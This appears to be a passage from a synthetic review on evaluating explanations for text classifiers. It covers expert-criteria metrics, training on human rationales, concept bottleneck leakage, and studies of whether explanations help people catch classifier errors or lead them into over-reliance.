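An explanation can therefore score 1 even if nothing in it influenced the label. The legal argument about Ms K.'s eviction could score 1 even though the classifier responded mainly to the mention of her children. A faithful explanation that gives the word "film" as the reason for calling a review positive would score 0. Havaldar and colleagues warn that explanations which don't match expert reasoning may rest on spurious features. A low score is therefore worth investigating, but a high score does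 not rule out spurious features.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) use the term "expressed" clinical reasoning in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* to reflect the same limit. They state that a score is not direct evidence of a model's internal process.

### Criteria written for each case

T-FIX applies one list to every example of a task. The main alternative is a rubric for each example, in which experts write what a good response to that case must contain. OpenAI's HealthBench is the largest medical example. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten each. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. Such rubrics can include the decisive fact in a case, which a general list can't, but an expert has to write a new one for each new case.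 *RubricRAG* (2026) describes this work as tedious and demanding even for specialists, and tries to reduce it by giving a language model related material before it drafts the criteria.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had doctors write out the reasoning steps for 500 medical questions. A model's score for a question is

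required steps that the explanation covers / all required steps

In one question, a man develops a fever and cough after a week in hospital. The reasoning must include three steps: the signs suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests pneumonia caught in hospital, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients. Llama 3.3 covered the first two steps but named the wrong bacterium, so it scored 2/3.

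Dividing by the number of required steps instead of the number of stated claims can reverse a ranking. Suppose an expert requires three points about the message with the Friday deadline: the apology, the softened request and the deadline.

| Explanation | T-FIX score | Required points covered |
|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 0.5 | 3/3 |
| First two claims only | 1.0 | 2/3 |

Reporting coverage alongside T-FIX would expose both the invented friendship, which coverage doesn't penalise, and the missing deadline, which T-FIX doesn't penalise. Jiang and colleagues similarly use separate 1-to-5 scales for factual accuracy and completeness. Their rubric still depends on criteria written for each case, and they have not yet tested whether clinicians apply it consistently.

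Zhou and colleagues also show that a judge depends heavily on the experts' steps. The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' at 0.68 to 0.87 when it had the steps, but at only 0.01 to 0.27 when it didn't. Without the steps, it also gave every model at least 0.82, while the doctors gave none more than 0.76. Some of this difference is expected, because the doctors scored the explanations against the same steps. The result is still a reason for caution about T-FIX, whose judge has general criteria but no answer for the particular case. The automated method took about 5 hours, compared with 62 for the doctors, but it needs a capable judge. Three small models gave scores of 0.70 to 0.89 to explanations that larger models scored at about 0.54.

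Experts can rate explanations directly, without a language model, but they still disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore a little under 0.4, close to the kappas in the T-FIX annotation study.

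Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement, because differences in general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The criterion being applied explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recommend filling such gaps in the cases before anyone rates the responses, although this would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

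## Does training on experts' reasons make a classifier use them?

Developers can also train a classifier on experts' reasons, hoping it will learn to decide for the same reasons. For example, after training on people's highlights, the classifier that labels reviews as positive because they contain "film" might highlight "Superb acting" instead. It may have stopped relying on "film", or it may rely on it as much as before and only highlight different words. Its score for agreement with experts would be equally high in both cases.

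### A penalty on the explanation

The most direct method penalises the classifier during training when its explanation differs from a person's. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the combined loss as

loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The first term is low when the correct label has a high probability. The second is low when the attributions match the human rationale, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a person marks "Superb acting" in "Superb acting in a film that drags". If the attribution method is attention, the target is 0.5 for each marked word and 0 for the other five. A classifier with attention of 0.2 on "Superb", 0.2 on "acting" and 0.6 on "film" has an average error of (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 7, or about 0.17. Training reduces this error by moving attention from "film" to the marked words.

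The attribution method has to be fast because it runs at every training step. Attention is therefore a common choice, as in the hate speech classifiers described earlier. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a more recent hate speech project, weights the attention loss at 0.3 and the classification loss at 0.7.

Attention in the last layer covers only the last step of the computation. By then, the representation of one word can carry information about others, so the last layer can put all its attention on "Superb" and "acting" while the label still depends on "film".

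Ferreira and colleagues looked for this effect in sentiment classifiers trained on film-review sentences. They compared ordinary training with two ways of using rationales: the combined loss, and a method that minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a strict limit. They applied each to attention in the last layer and to attention rollout, which combines all the layers. They then checked the results with DecompX, which tracks contributions through the whole network and was not used in training. The first three columns of numbers show how well each method's scores separate marked words from unmarked ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

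| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX | F1, film-review sentences | F1, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Combined loss, last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Combined loss, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Strict limit, last-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
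| Strict limit, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Training with the combined loss on last-layer attention made the attention resemble human highlights, but DecompX attributions hardly changed. The score for ALTI, which was also not used in training, rose from 59.0 to 64.5, so the training may have had some effect on the rest of the network. Only a strict limit on a method that covers the whole network changed all the attributions, and it made the classifier less accurate.

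The combined loss improved the average F1 on long film reviews. Ferreira and colleagues found that this was largely because fewer runs went badly, and that agreement with human rationales didn't predict which classifiers would do well on new kinds of text. Rationale training can therefore improve a classifier without making it use the rationales.

The fall in accuracy under the strict limit doesn't prove that human reasons are bad for a classifier to use. The rationales came from an automatic rule applied to older sentiment labels for phrases, and the strict limit discourages the classifier from using any word outside them, even one that changes their meaning. The experiments also covered only one language model and only sentiment, where words outside the rationales may matter more or less than in law or medicine.

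### How to tell whether reliance has changed

A developer can check an attribution by using a second method or by editing the text and running the classifier again. The table shows invented results for the film review.

| Test | Before rationale training | Only the explanation changed | Reliance changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on "Superb acting" | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of attribution on "Superb acting", by a method not used in training | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
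| Fall in probability when "movie" replaces "film" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Fall in probability when "Wooden" replaces "Superb" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The first row can't distinguish the last two columns, because training directly optimised the number in that row. The edits can distinguish them, but a developer would only think to replace "film" after suspecting that the classifier relies on it. Developers don't need to know the shortcut in advance to test the classifier on reviews from other websites, where "film" and "movie" no longer go with particular opinions.

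Interpreting a gain in accuracy also requires a control. If a classifier trained on randomly chosen highlights of the same length improves as much, the experts' choice of words didn't cause the improvement.

### Where highlights improve predictions

Kamp and colleagues also tried a combined loss on last-layer attention, using their four small language models and 14 versions of their six datasets. The datasets covered arguments, film reviews, hate speech, inference, and two artificial tasks in which the classifier detects whether a sentence contains, for instance, a person's name or an adverb phrase. They trained each classifier three times with the rationales and three times without, and counted an improvement as consistent if it held when they repeatedly resampled those runs.

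| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Consistent improvements | Task with the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 | Arguments on new topics |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 | Hate speech |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 | Hate speech |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | Sentences with subordinate clauses |

BERT showed the clearest gain, in classifying arguments. Rationales raised its F1 by 14% on topics missing from the training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Argument classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics, and rationales may direct them to wording that marks an argument on any topic. But the other three models didn't improve on new topics, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the task.

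With only three runs in each condition, chance alone could produce some consistent improvements. Even if rationales had no effect, all three runs with them would beat all three without them one time in 20, or about three times in 56 comparisons. Some of the ten consistent improvements may be luck, though it would be surprising if chance produced five for BERT alone.

As described earlier, a rationale's sufficiency did not predict the gain from training on it. Kamp and colleagues also trained models to pick out the rationale words, and sufficiency was unrelated to how well the models learned to do so. Someone with a limited budget therefore can't use sufficiency to decide which tasks to collect rationales for.

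### Rationales or more labelled reports?

Highlights can also serve as extra training examples. The developer cuts out a highlighted passage, gives it the label of the whole document, and adds it to the training data as a short document. Metzner, Gao and colleagues tested this on pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah (*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, 2025). The classifier had to identify where in the body a cancer started, choosing from 69 sites. Specialists had highlighted the evidence in many of the reports. These rationales were about 14 words long, in reports of nearly 600 words.

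All the classifiers in the comparison learned from the same 87,252 reports. Some also received rationales, and others received more labelled reports instead. The researchers used a model for long medical texts, with and without an extra attention mechanism for phrases. They also tried keeping only rationales with a sufficiency above 0.2, on a reversed scale where higher is better.

| Added to the 87,252 reports | Basic: accuracy | Basic: macro F1 | With phrase attention: accuracy | With phrase attention: macro F1 |
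|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| 94,176 rationales with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Both versions performed best when trained on more reports. Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who mainly wants accuracy should get more labelled reports, and should collect rationales for existing ones only when no more reports are available. Adding 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites generally worsened the classifiers' overall performance. For kidney cancer, the basic version's F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.522 with 100 rationales and 0.554 with 500, then fell to 0.432 with 1,000. A stricter sufficiency threshold didn't help consistently either.

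The advantage of more reports may be smaller than it looks. With phrase attention, the difference in macro F1 between using rationales and using more reports was only 0.008. The published confidence intervals were calculated as if macro F1 were a simple percentage of 22,012 reports, but macro F1 gives rare cancers the same weight as common ones, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The extra reports also had an advantage unrelated to their length. Specialists highlighted evidence when they disagreed with an earlier program's proposed diagnosis, so the 87,252 original reports probably include many unusual cases. The extra reports, like most of the test reports, were selected at random and would have made the training data more typical. The study also compares equal numbers of rationales and extra reports without accounting for the work each requires. A specialist who has just read a report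 to label it can highlight a phrase in seconds, and Metzner and colleagues agree that collecting labels and rationales together gives the best return.

They also trained the basic version on reports with the rationales removed. Its accuracy on full reports was 0.881, almost the same as the 0.885 it reached when trained with the rationales left in. Training on rationales alone gave 0.801. The rest of a report evidently contains enough clues to identify the cancer site, so a classifier can do almost as well without learning the experts' reasons.

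Metzner and colleagues measured "explainability" by how often the words with the most attention were ones that specialists had marked, which is a measure of plausibility. This overlap was highest for classifiers trained on reports and rationales, but with one of the two attention mechanisms, training on extra reports produced about as much overlap. They calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness only for the human rationales, not for the classifiers' own explanations, so the results don't show whether rationales made those explanations more faithful.

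### Training against known shortcuts

Experts can instead identify what a classifier should ignore. Santosh, Xu and colleagues took this approach in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022). Their classifier had learned from paragraph numbers, which are lower in inadmissible cases. When they removed the numbers from the test cases, its F1 fell by about 30 points to 51. Inserting the word "represented" into a case where the Court had found a violation could also reverse the prediction, because inadmissible cases usually open with a sentence about the applicant's lawyer.

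Their method has four steps:

1. Delete the paragraph numbers.
2. Train simple decision trees to predict the outcome from individual words, remove the words they use, and repeat.
3. Have a legal expert sort the removed words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones.
4. Train the classifier so that its internal features don't reveal the irrelevant words, the length of the text or the accused state.

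For the last step, they attach a small helper network for each cue, which tries to guess the cue from the classifier's features. The helpers learn to guess well, while the part of the classifier that produces the features learns to minimise

classification loss − Σ λₖ × (loss of helper k)

Because of the minus sign, training favors features that make the helpers' predictions inaccurate. If a helper can't predict from the features whether a case contains "represented", the rest of the classifier probably can't use that word.

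The table gives the percentage of the classifier's most important paragraphs, according to integrated gradients, that experts had also marked.

| Task | Random paragraphs | Ordinary training | Numbers removed | All cues suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the state violate any article? | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Which articles did it violate? | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |

Agreement improved on both tasks with almost no change in F1, but more than half of the paragraphs were still ones the experts hadn't marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the classifier came to rely partly on other irrelevant cues that their procedure didn't find.

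This approach has an advantage over a penalty on attention because it changes the information available to the classifier, not just its explanation. Sorting a list of words also takes an expert much less time than marking whole cases. However, a helper may fail because it is too weak, even when the information is still there. A developer should therefore train a new, stronger helper on the finished features, and insert "represented" into test cases again to see whether predictions still change.

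### When debiasing changes only the explanations

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, by El Kacemi and colleagues, examines whether reducing bias also affects explanations. It draws on a psychological theory that people stereotype groups by how warm and competent they seem. The researchers trained LEGAL-BERT on 9,000 human rights cases, adding a penalty that pushed apart its internal representations of words with opposite meanings on these two scales. As a control, they repeated the training with the same words paired at random. They trained a new ordinary classifier for each comparison and averaged five runs.

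| Measure | Ordinary | Opposite words | Ordinary | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.657 |
| Gap in predictions, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Gap in predictions, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Sufficiency of SHAP's top 5% of tokens (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

The penalty didn't make predictions fairer, and sufficiency got worse in all five runs. Random pairs had the same effects, so the psychological theory can't explain them. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that a change in explanations isn't evidence of a change in fairness, so developers have to measure fairness directly. That conclusion is sound, but the fairness result for gender is weak because only 69 of the 1,000 test cases contained none of the words the researchers used to identify gender.

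Their claim that the explanations became less faithful is less certain. If the explanations identify important words, keeping more of those words should bring the classifier's score closer to the original and so improve sufficiency. For the ordinary classifier, sufficiency barely changed, from 0.129 with the top 1% of tokens to 0.128 with the top 10%. For the debiased classifier, it got worse, from 0.160 to 0.180, so the penalty may mainly have changed how the classifier responds to a text that consists almost entirely of masks. SHAP also had only 128 samples to score up to 512 tokens. Integrated gradients, which doesn't use sampling, gave worse sufficiency too, but it used the same masked texts. Comparing the top tokens with random ones would show whether the explanations really got worse.

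### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes the reasons part of the computation by first scoring the text on named concepts and then calculating the label from those scores. In a restaurant-review example from *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), the concept "food" can be positive, negative or unknown. If the label's score is 1.5 × food + 1.0 × service, a review that praises the food (+1) and criticises the service (−1) receives 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5, and the user can see how much each concept contributed.

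Experts can write the concepts, or a language model can propose them. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes the Text Bottleneck Model, which repeatedly looks for new concepts in the texts that the current classifier gets most wrong. This search is expensive, and its evaluation used datasets of only about 250 examples. Using concepts need not reduce accuracy much, and the classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) sometimes did better than ordinary ones. That paper tested what it calls faithfulness by asking people to judge explanations, so the result is evidence of plausibility.

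A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model has one concept, "praises the acting", and 100 reviews all praise the acting. The 50 positive reviews say "film", and the 50 negative ones say "movie".

| Reviews | Do they praise the acting? | Model's concept score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that say "film" | Yes | 0.9 | Positive |
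| 50 that say "movie" | Yes | 0.8 | Negative |

The true answer is "yes" for every review, so a classifier given only that answer could be right just half the time. But if the second stage learns to label scores above 0.85 as positive, it will be right every time. The difference between 0.9 and 0.8 encodes "film" rather than anything about acting. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, which here is 50 percentage points. If an expert corrects every score to 1, that difference disappears and accuracy falls to 50%, even though the corrections are right.

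Training both stages together encourages such codes, as it can in select-then-predict models. Developers can reduce the problem by training the first stage only on experts' answers about each concept, then freezing it and passing "yes" or "no" to the second stage instead of a decimal. Even then, the first stage's wrong answers can carry information about the label, for instance if it tends to miss praise in reviews that say "movie".

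*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) avoids hidden scores when classifying images. A language model describes each image in a caption, and the classifier receives only the caption. The paper calls this design free of leakage by construction. The classifier can still rely on an irrelevant detail, but only one that appears in the caption, where a person can read it.

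A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept and its true value each reveal about the label. In its image tests, a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts had almost no leakage (0.002, against 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck).

The model in *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) learns its concepts from the labels alone, and a language model names them afterwards from typical phrases. To test whether the label depends on the concepts, the paper compares the effect of switching off those that most support a prediction with the effect of switching off the same number at random. The model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier on toxic comments, but less accurate on emotions.

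The switching test shows that the label depends on a concept, but not that the concept's name is right. A concept named "threats" might actually respond to mentions of a religious group. If the model labels a comment toxic because of that concept, switching it off will still change the label. Ranjbar and colleagues recognise this limit and treat the names as summaries of evidence. To test a name, a developer can remove the threat from a comment but keep the mention of the religious group, then do the reverse, and see which edit changes the concept's score.

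## Do explanations help people judge a classifier's output?

The tests described so far compare explanations with the classifier or with experts' criteria. They don't show whether people make better use of the classifier after reading an explanation. Whether they do depends on what they are using it for, and each use needs its own measure.

| Use | Measure |
|---|---|
| Predicting what the model will do | Share of the model's outputs that people guess correctly, with and without the explanation |
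| Catching errors | Share of wrong labels that people reject, alongside the share of correct labels they accept |
| Deciding faster | Time per decision, provided that accuracy doesn't fall |
| Finding a faulty cue | How often people identify the cue, or choose the classifier that does better on new texts |
| Contesting a decision | How often people find the real ground for the decision, and whether justified challenges succeed more often |

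### One method, three results

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) used three tasks to compare nine ways of highlighting words or phrases. The classifiers were small neural networks that labelled product reviews and scientific abstracts. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, and people with university training in relevant subjects judged the abstracts.

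In the first task, participants saw highlights from two classifiers that had given the same label, and chose the more reasonable classifier. One classifier was clearly worse, with an F1 of 0.81 on reviews against the other's 0.90. In the second task, participants saw only the highlighted words and guessed the classifier's label. In the third, which used low-confidence predictions, they saw the label probabilities and the strongest words for and against the prediction, then guessed the correct label without seeing the text.

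Scores run from −1 (confident and wrong every time) to 1 (confident and right every time). The table gives the scores for reviews, then for abstracts.

| Highlights | Choose the better classifier | Guess its label | Judge uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |

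LIME was the best method for helping people guess the classifier's label, and it worked nearly as well when the label was wrong (0.64 on both datasets). It gave almost no help with the other two tasks. On uncertain predictions about reviews, people who saw the words LIME selected scored 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, so they mostly followed the classifier. Words that make a wrong label look natural help people predict that label, but don't help them correct it. People who can read the whole text might do better.

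Written explanations can also make a model more predictable. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to altered questions. Both did better with the model's explanations, although the size of the gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but all its predictors were language models. These results suggest that the explanations contain information about the model, but a person who can predict a model's next answer may still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

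### How a convincing explanation can make decisions worse

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. An explanation can encourage this by directing attention to whatever supports the label. If a classifier labels a review positive and highlights its opening praise, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint at the end. Written reasons carry a similar risk because, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations can create, even when the advice is incorrect.

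Average accuracy can conceal the problem. Suppose that there are two possible labels, and that an explanation makes people more willing to accept both correct and wrong ones (the figures are invented):

| | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 30% | 60% |
| People's accuracy if the classifier is right 90% of the time | 79% | 85% |
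| People's accuracy if the classifier is right 60% of the time | 76% | 70% |

The explanation makes people more accurate with the better classifier and less accurate with the worse one. It would leave their accuracy unchanged with a classifier that is right 75% of the time. With either classifier, people catch only 40% of the errors when they see the explanation, compared with 70% when they don't. A platform that employs moderators specifically to catch errors would therefore be worse off with the explanation, even where it raised average accuracy.

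A study of over-reliance has to include wrong labels and report the results for them separately. It also needs a control group that sees the label without an explanation, because if the control group sees only the text, any change might come from the label itself. Alternatively, the study can show each person the prediction first and the explanation afterwards, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes. The proportion of wrong labels also matters, because people may stay more alert when half the labels are wrong than when one in twenty is.

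### Accuracy with and without explanations

Early studies often found that people made better decisions with a classifier and its explanations than on their own. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that the classifier alone would have done better still in these studies. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help, while the classifier was right 87% of the time.

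Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate: beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people. The control group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations.

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's label and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlights for the label reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or test questions either. When the model was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and test questions but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious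 to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

More recent work tests explanations that language models write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such effect of explanations when the evidence was on the same screen. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight factual claims, each with a model's verdict of true or false, the model's certainty and two evidence documents. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

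| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Participants' use of the verdicts did not differ significantly, although the study could have missed small effects. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which covers the same experiment, adds that participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. If reading the evidence protects people from such explanations, the last row is concerning, because explanations led fewer participants to read all of it. The effect on accuracy might be worse where opening a document takes more effort. The experiment also can't show how often people would have reached the correct verdict, because their alternative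 to using the model's verdict was to do more research.

Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the system more also followed it more (correlation 0.43), but they report negative correlations within each of the three groups. These results can't all be right, because the groups barely differed in average trust or reliance. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about trust.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and cited sources of a system called CORA. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

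The published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time. Physicians with CORA's help did better than physicians alone but worse than CORA alone, the same pattern as in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues criticise. The cases where the physician and CORA initially disagreed, and one of them was right, show where the physicians went wrong.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
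|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The last row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also did not assign support at random. Physicians judged it after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. No group saw the answer alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the answer. But a gap of 57 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, especially because designers of such systems hope physicians will check whether the sources support the answer.

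The wider medical evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that isn't limited to text, covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

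### Faster decisions by professional moderators

For moderators who already judge posts well, explanations may improve speed more than accuracy. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested this with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one, in varying order.

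The generic explanation was a paragraph stating the rule the post seemed to break. The structured explanation marked words in the post and tagged their roles under the policy. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would tag "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

| | Generic | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
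| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |

Structured explanations reduced the moderators' time per post by 7.4%. At about 18 seconds per post, that saved about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Accuracy didn't change significantly. All the moderators who were slower with structured explanations had seen them in the first round, probably while they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. The researchers had varied the order to balance out such effects.

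The explanations came from human annotations, not from a classifier. Calabrese and colleagues gave false explanations to the 10% of posts that broke no rule and to another 10% that broke one. The other 80% had correct explanations. The best available model for producing such tags had an F1 of only 53%. The saving therefore shows what good explanations could achieve, and a less accurate system might slow moderators down. The moderators made no more mistakes on posts with wrong explanations, perhaps because they knew the policy well. Wrong explanations might mislead less experienced people more.

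### Choosing the legal ground

Someone who contests a removal has to know which rule the platform applied and why it might not fit. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied the related task of reporting a post, in which a user has to choose the law it breaks and give reasons. The 450 participants were laypeople in Germany. One group worked unaided, another saw a single legal provision selected by the AI with a short justification, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Each person in the two AI groups received correct help with one illegal post and misleading help with another.

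| | One justified provision | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Arguments on both sides helped most when the AI made a plausible mistake, such as choosing a closely related provision. They helped less when the provision was irrelevant, since people could more easily reject it without them. When the AI was right, the difference was not significant. If all four percentages held elsewhere, the single provision would still produce more correct choices overall once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time.

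The experiment can't show that the justification caused the over-reliance, because no group saw a selected provision without one. Participants may have followed the selection and ignored the justification. An appeal needs written reasons as well as the right provision, but neither form of help reliably improved the reasons that participants wrote. According to the paper's abstract, a single justified suggestion can make these reasons worse, but the results show no reliable difference between any of the groups.

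### Does the field's own language help?

The case for domain-aligned explanations is that professionals can more easily check reasons that use their own criteria. Several of these studies compare something like a domain-aligned explanation with a more generic one, but none isolates the effect of domain alignment.

Both explanations in Calabrese and colleagues' experiment used the platform's policy, so the vocabulary alone can't explain why only the structured one saved time. The structured explanation also linked the rule to particular words, was shorter, and appeared within the post. Researchers could test how much of the gain came from directing the moderators' attention by highlighting the same words without tags, and how much came from the tags' position by listing them below the post.

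Bansal and colleagues compared LIME's highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had selected as convincing evidence. These "expert" explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on either kind of review. But among participants judging beer reviews, 70% of those shown these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence. This shows that people can find a system more useful without making better decisions. The researcher was not a specialist using a profession's rules, so the study is only a weak test of domain alignment.

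Clinicians in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) similarly accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP values. The clinical explanation added an interpretation to the SHAP values, so it differed in content as well as language. Greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

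Explanations don't always make people more likely to accept a model's output. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation to a suggestion made clinicians no more likely to follow it. Several participants complained that the factors listed in the explanation were not physiologically plausible. Rewriting the explanation in better clinical language might prevent such complaints, but it wouldn't make the basis for the model's suggestions any sounder.

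Neither high scores for expert alignment nor lawyers' ratings of rationales can show whether explanations help people judge a classifier's output, because in both cases nobody uses the explanation to make a decision. A lawyer could rate the legal argument about Ms K.'s eviction highly and still be misled by the classifier's next wrong label.
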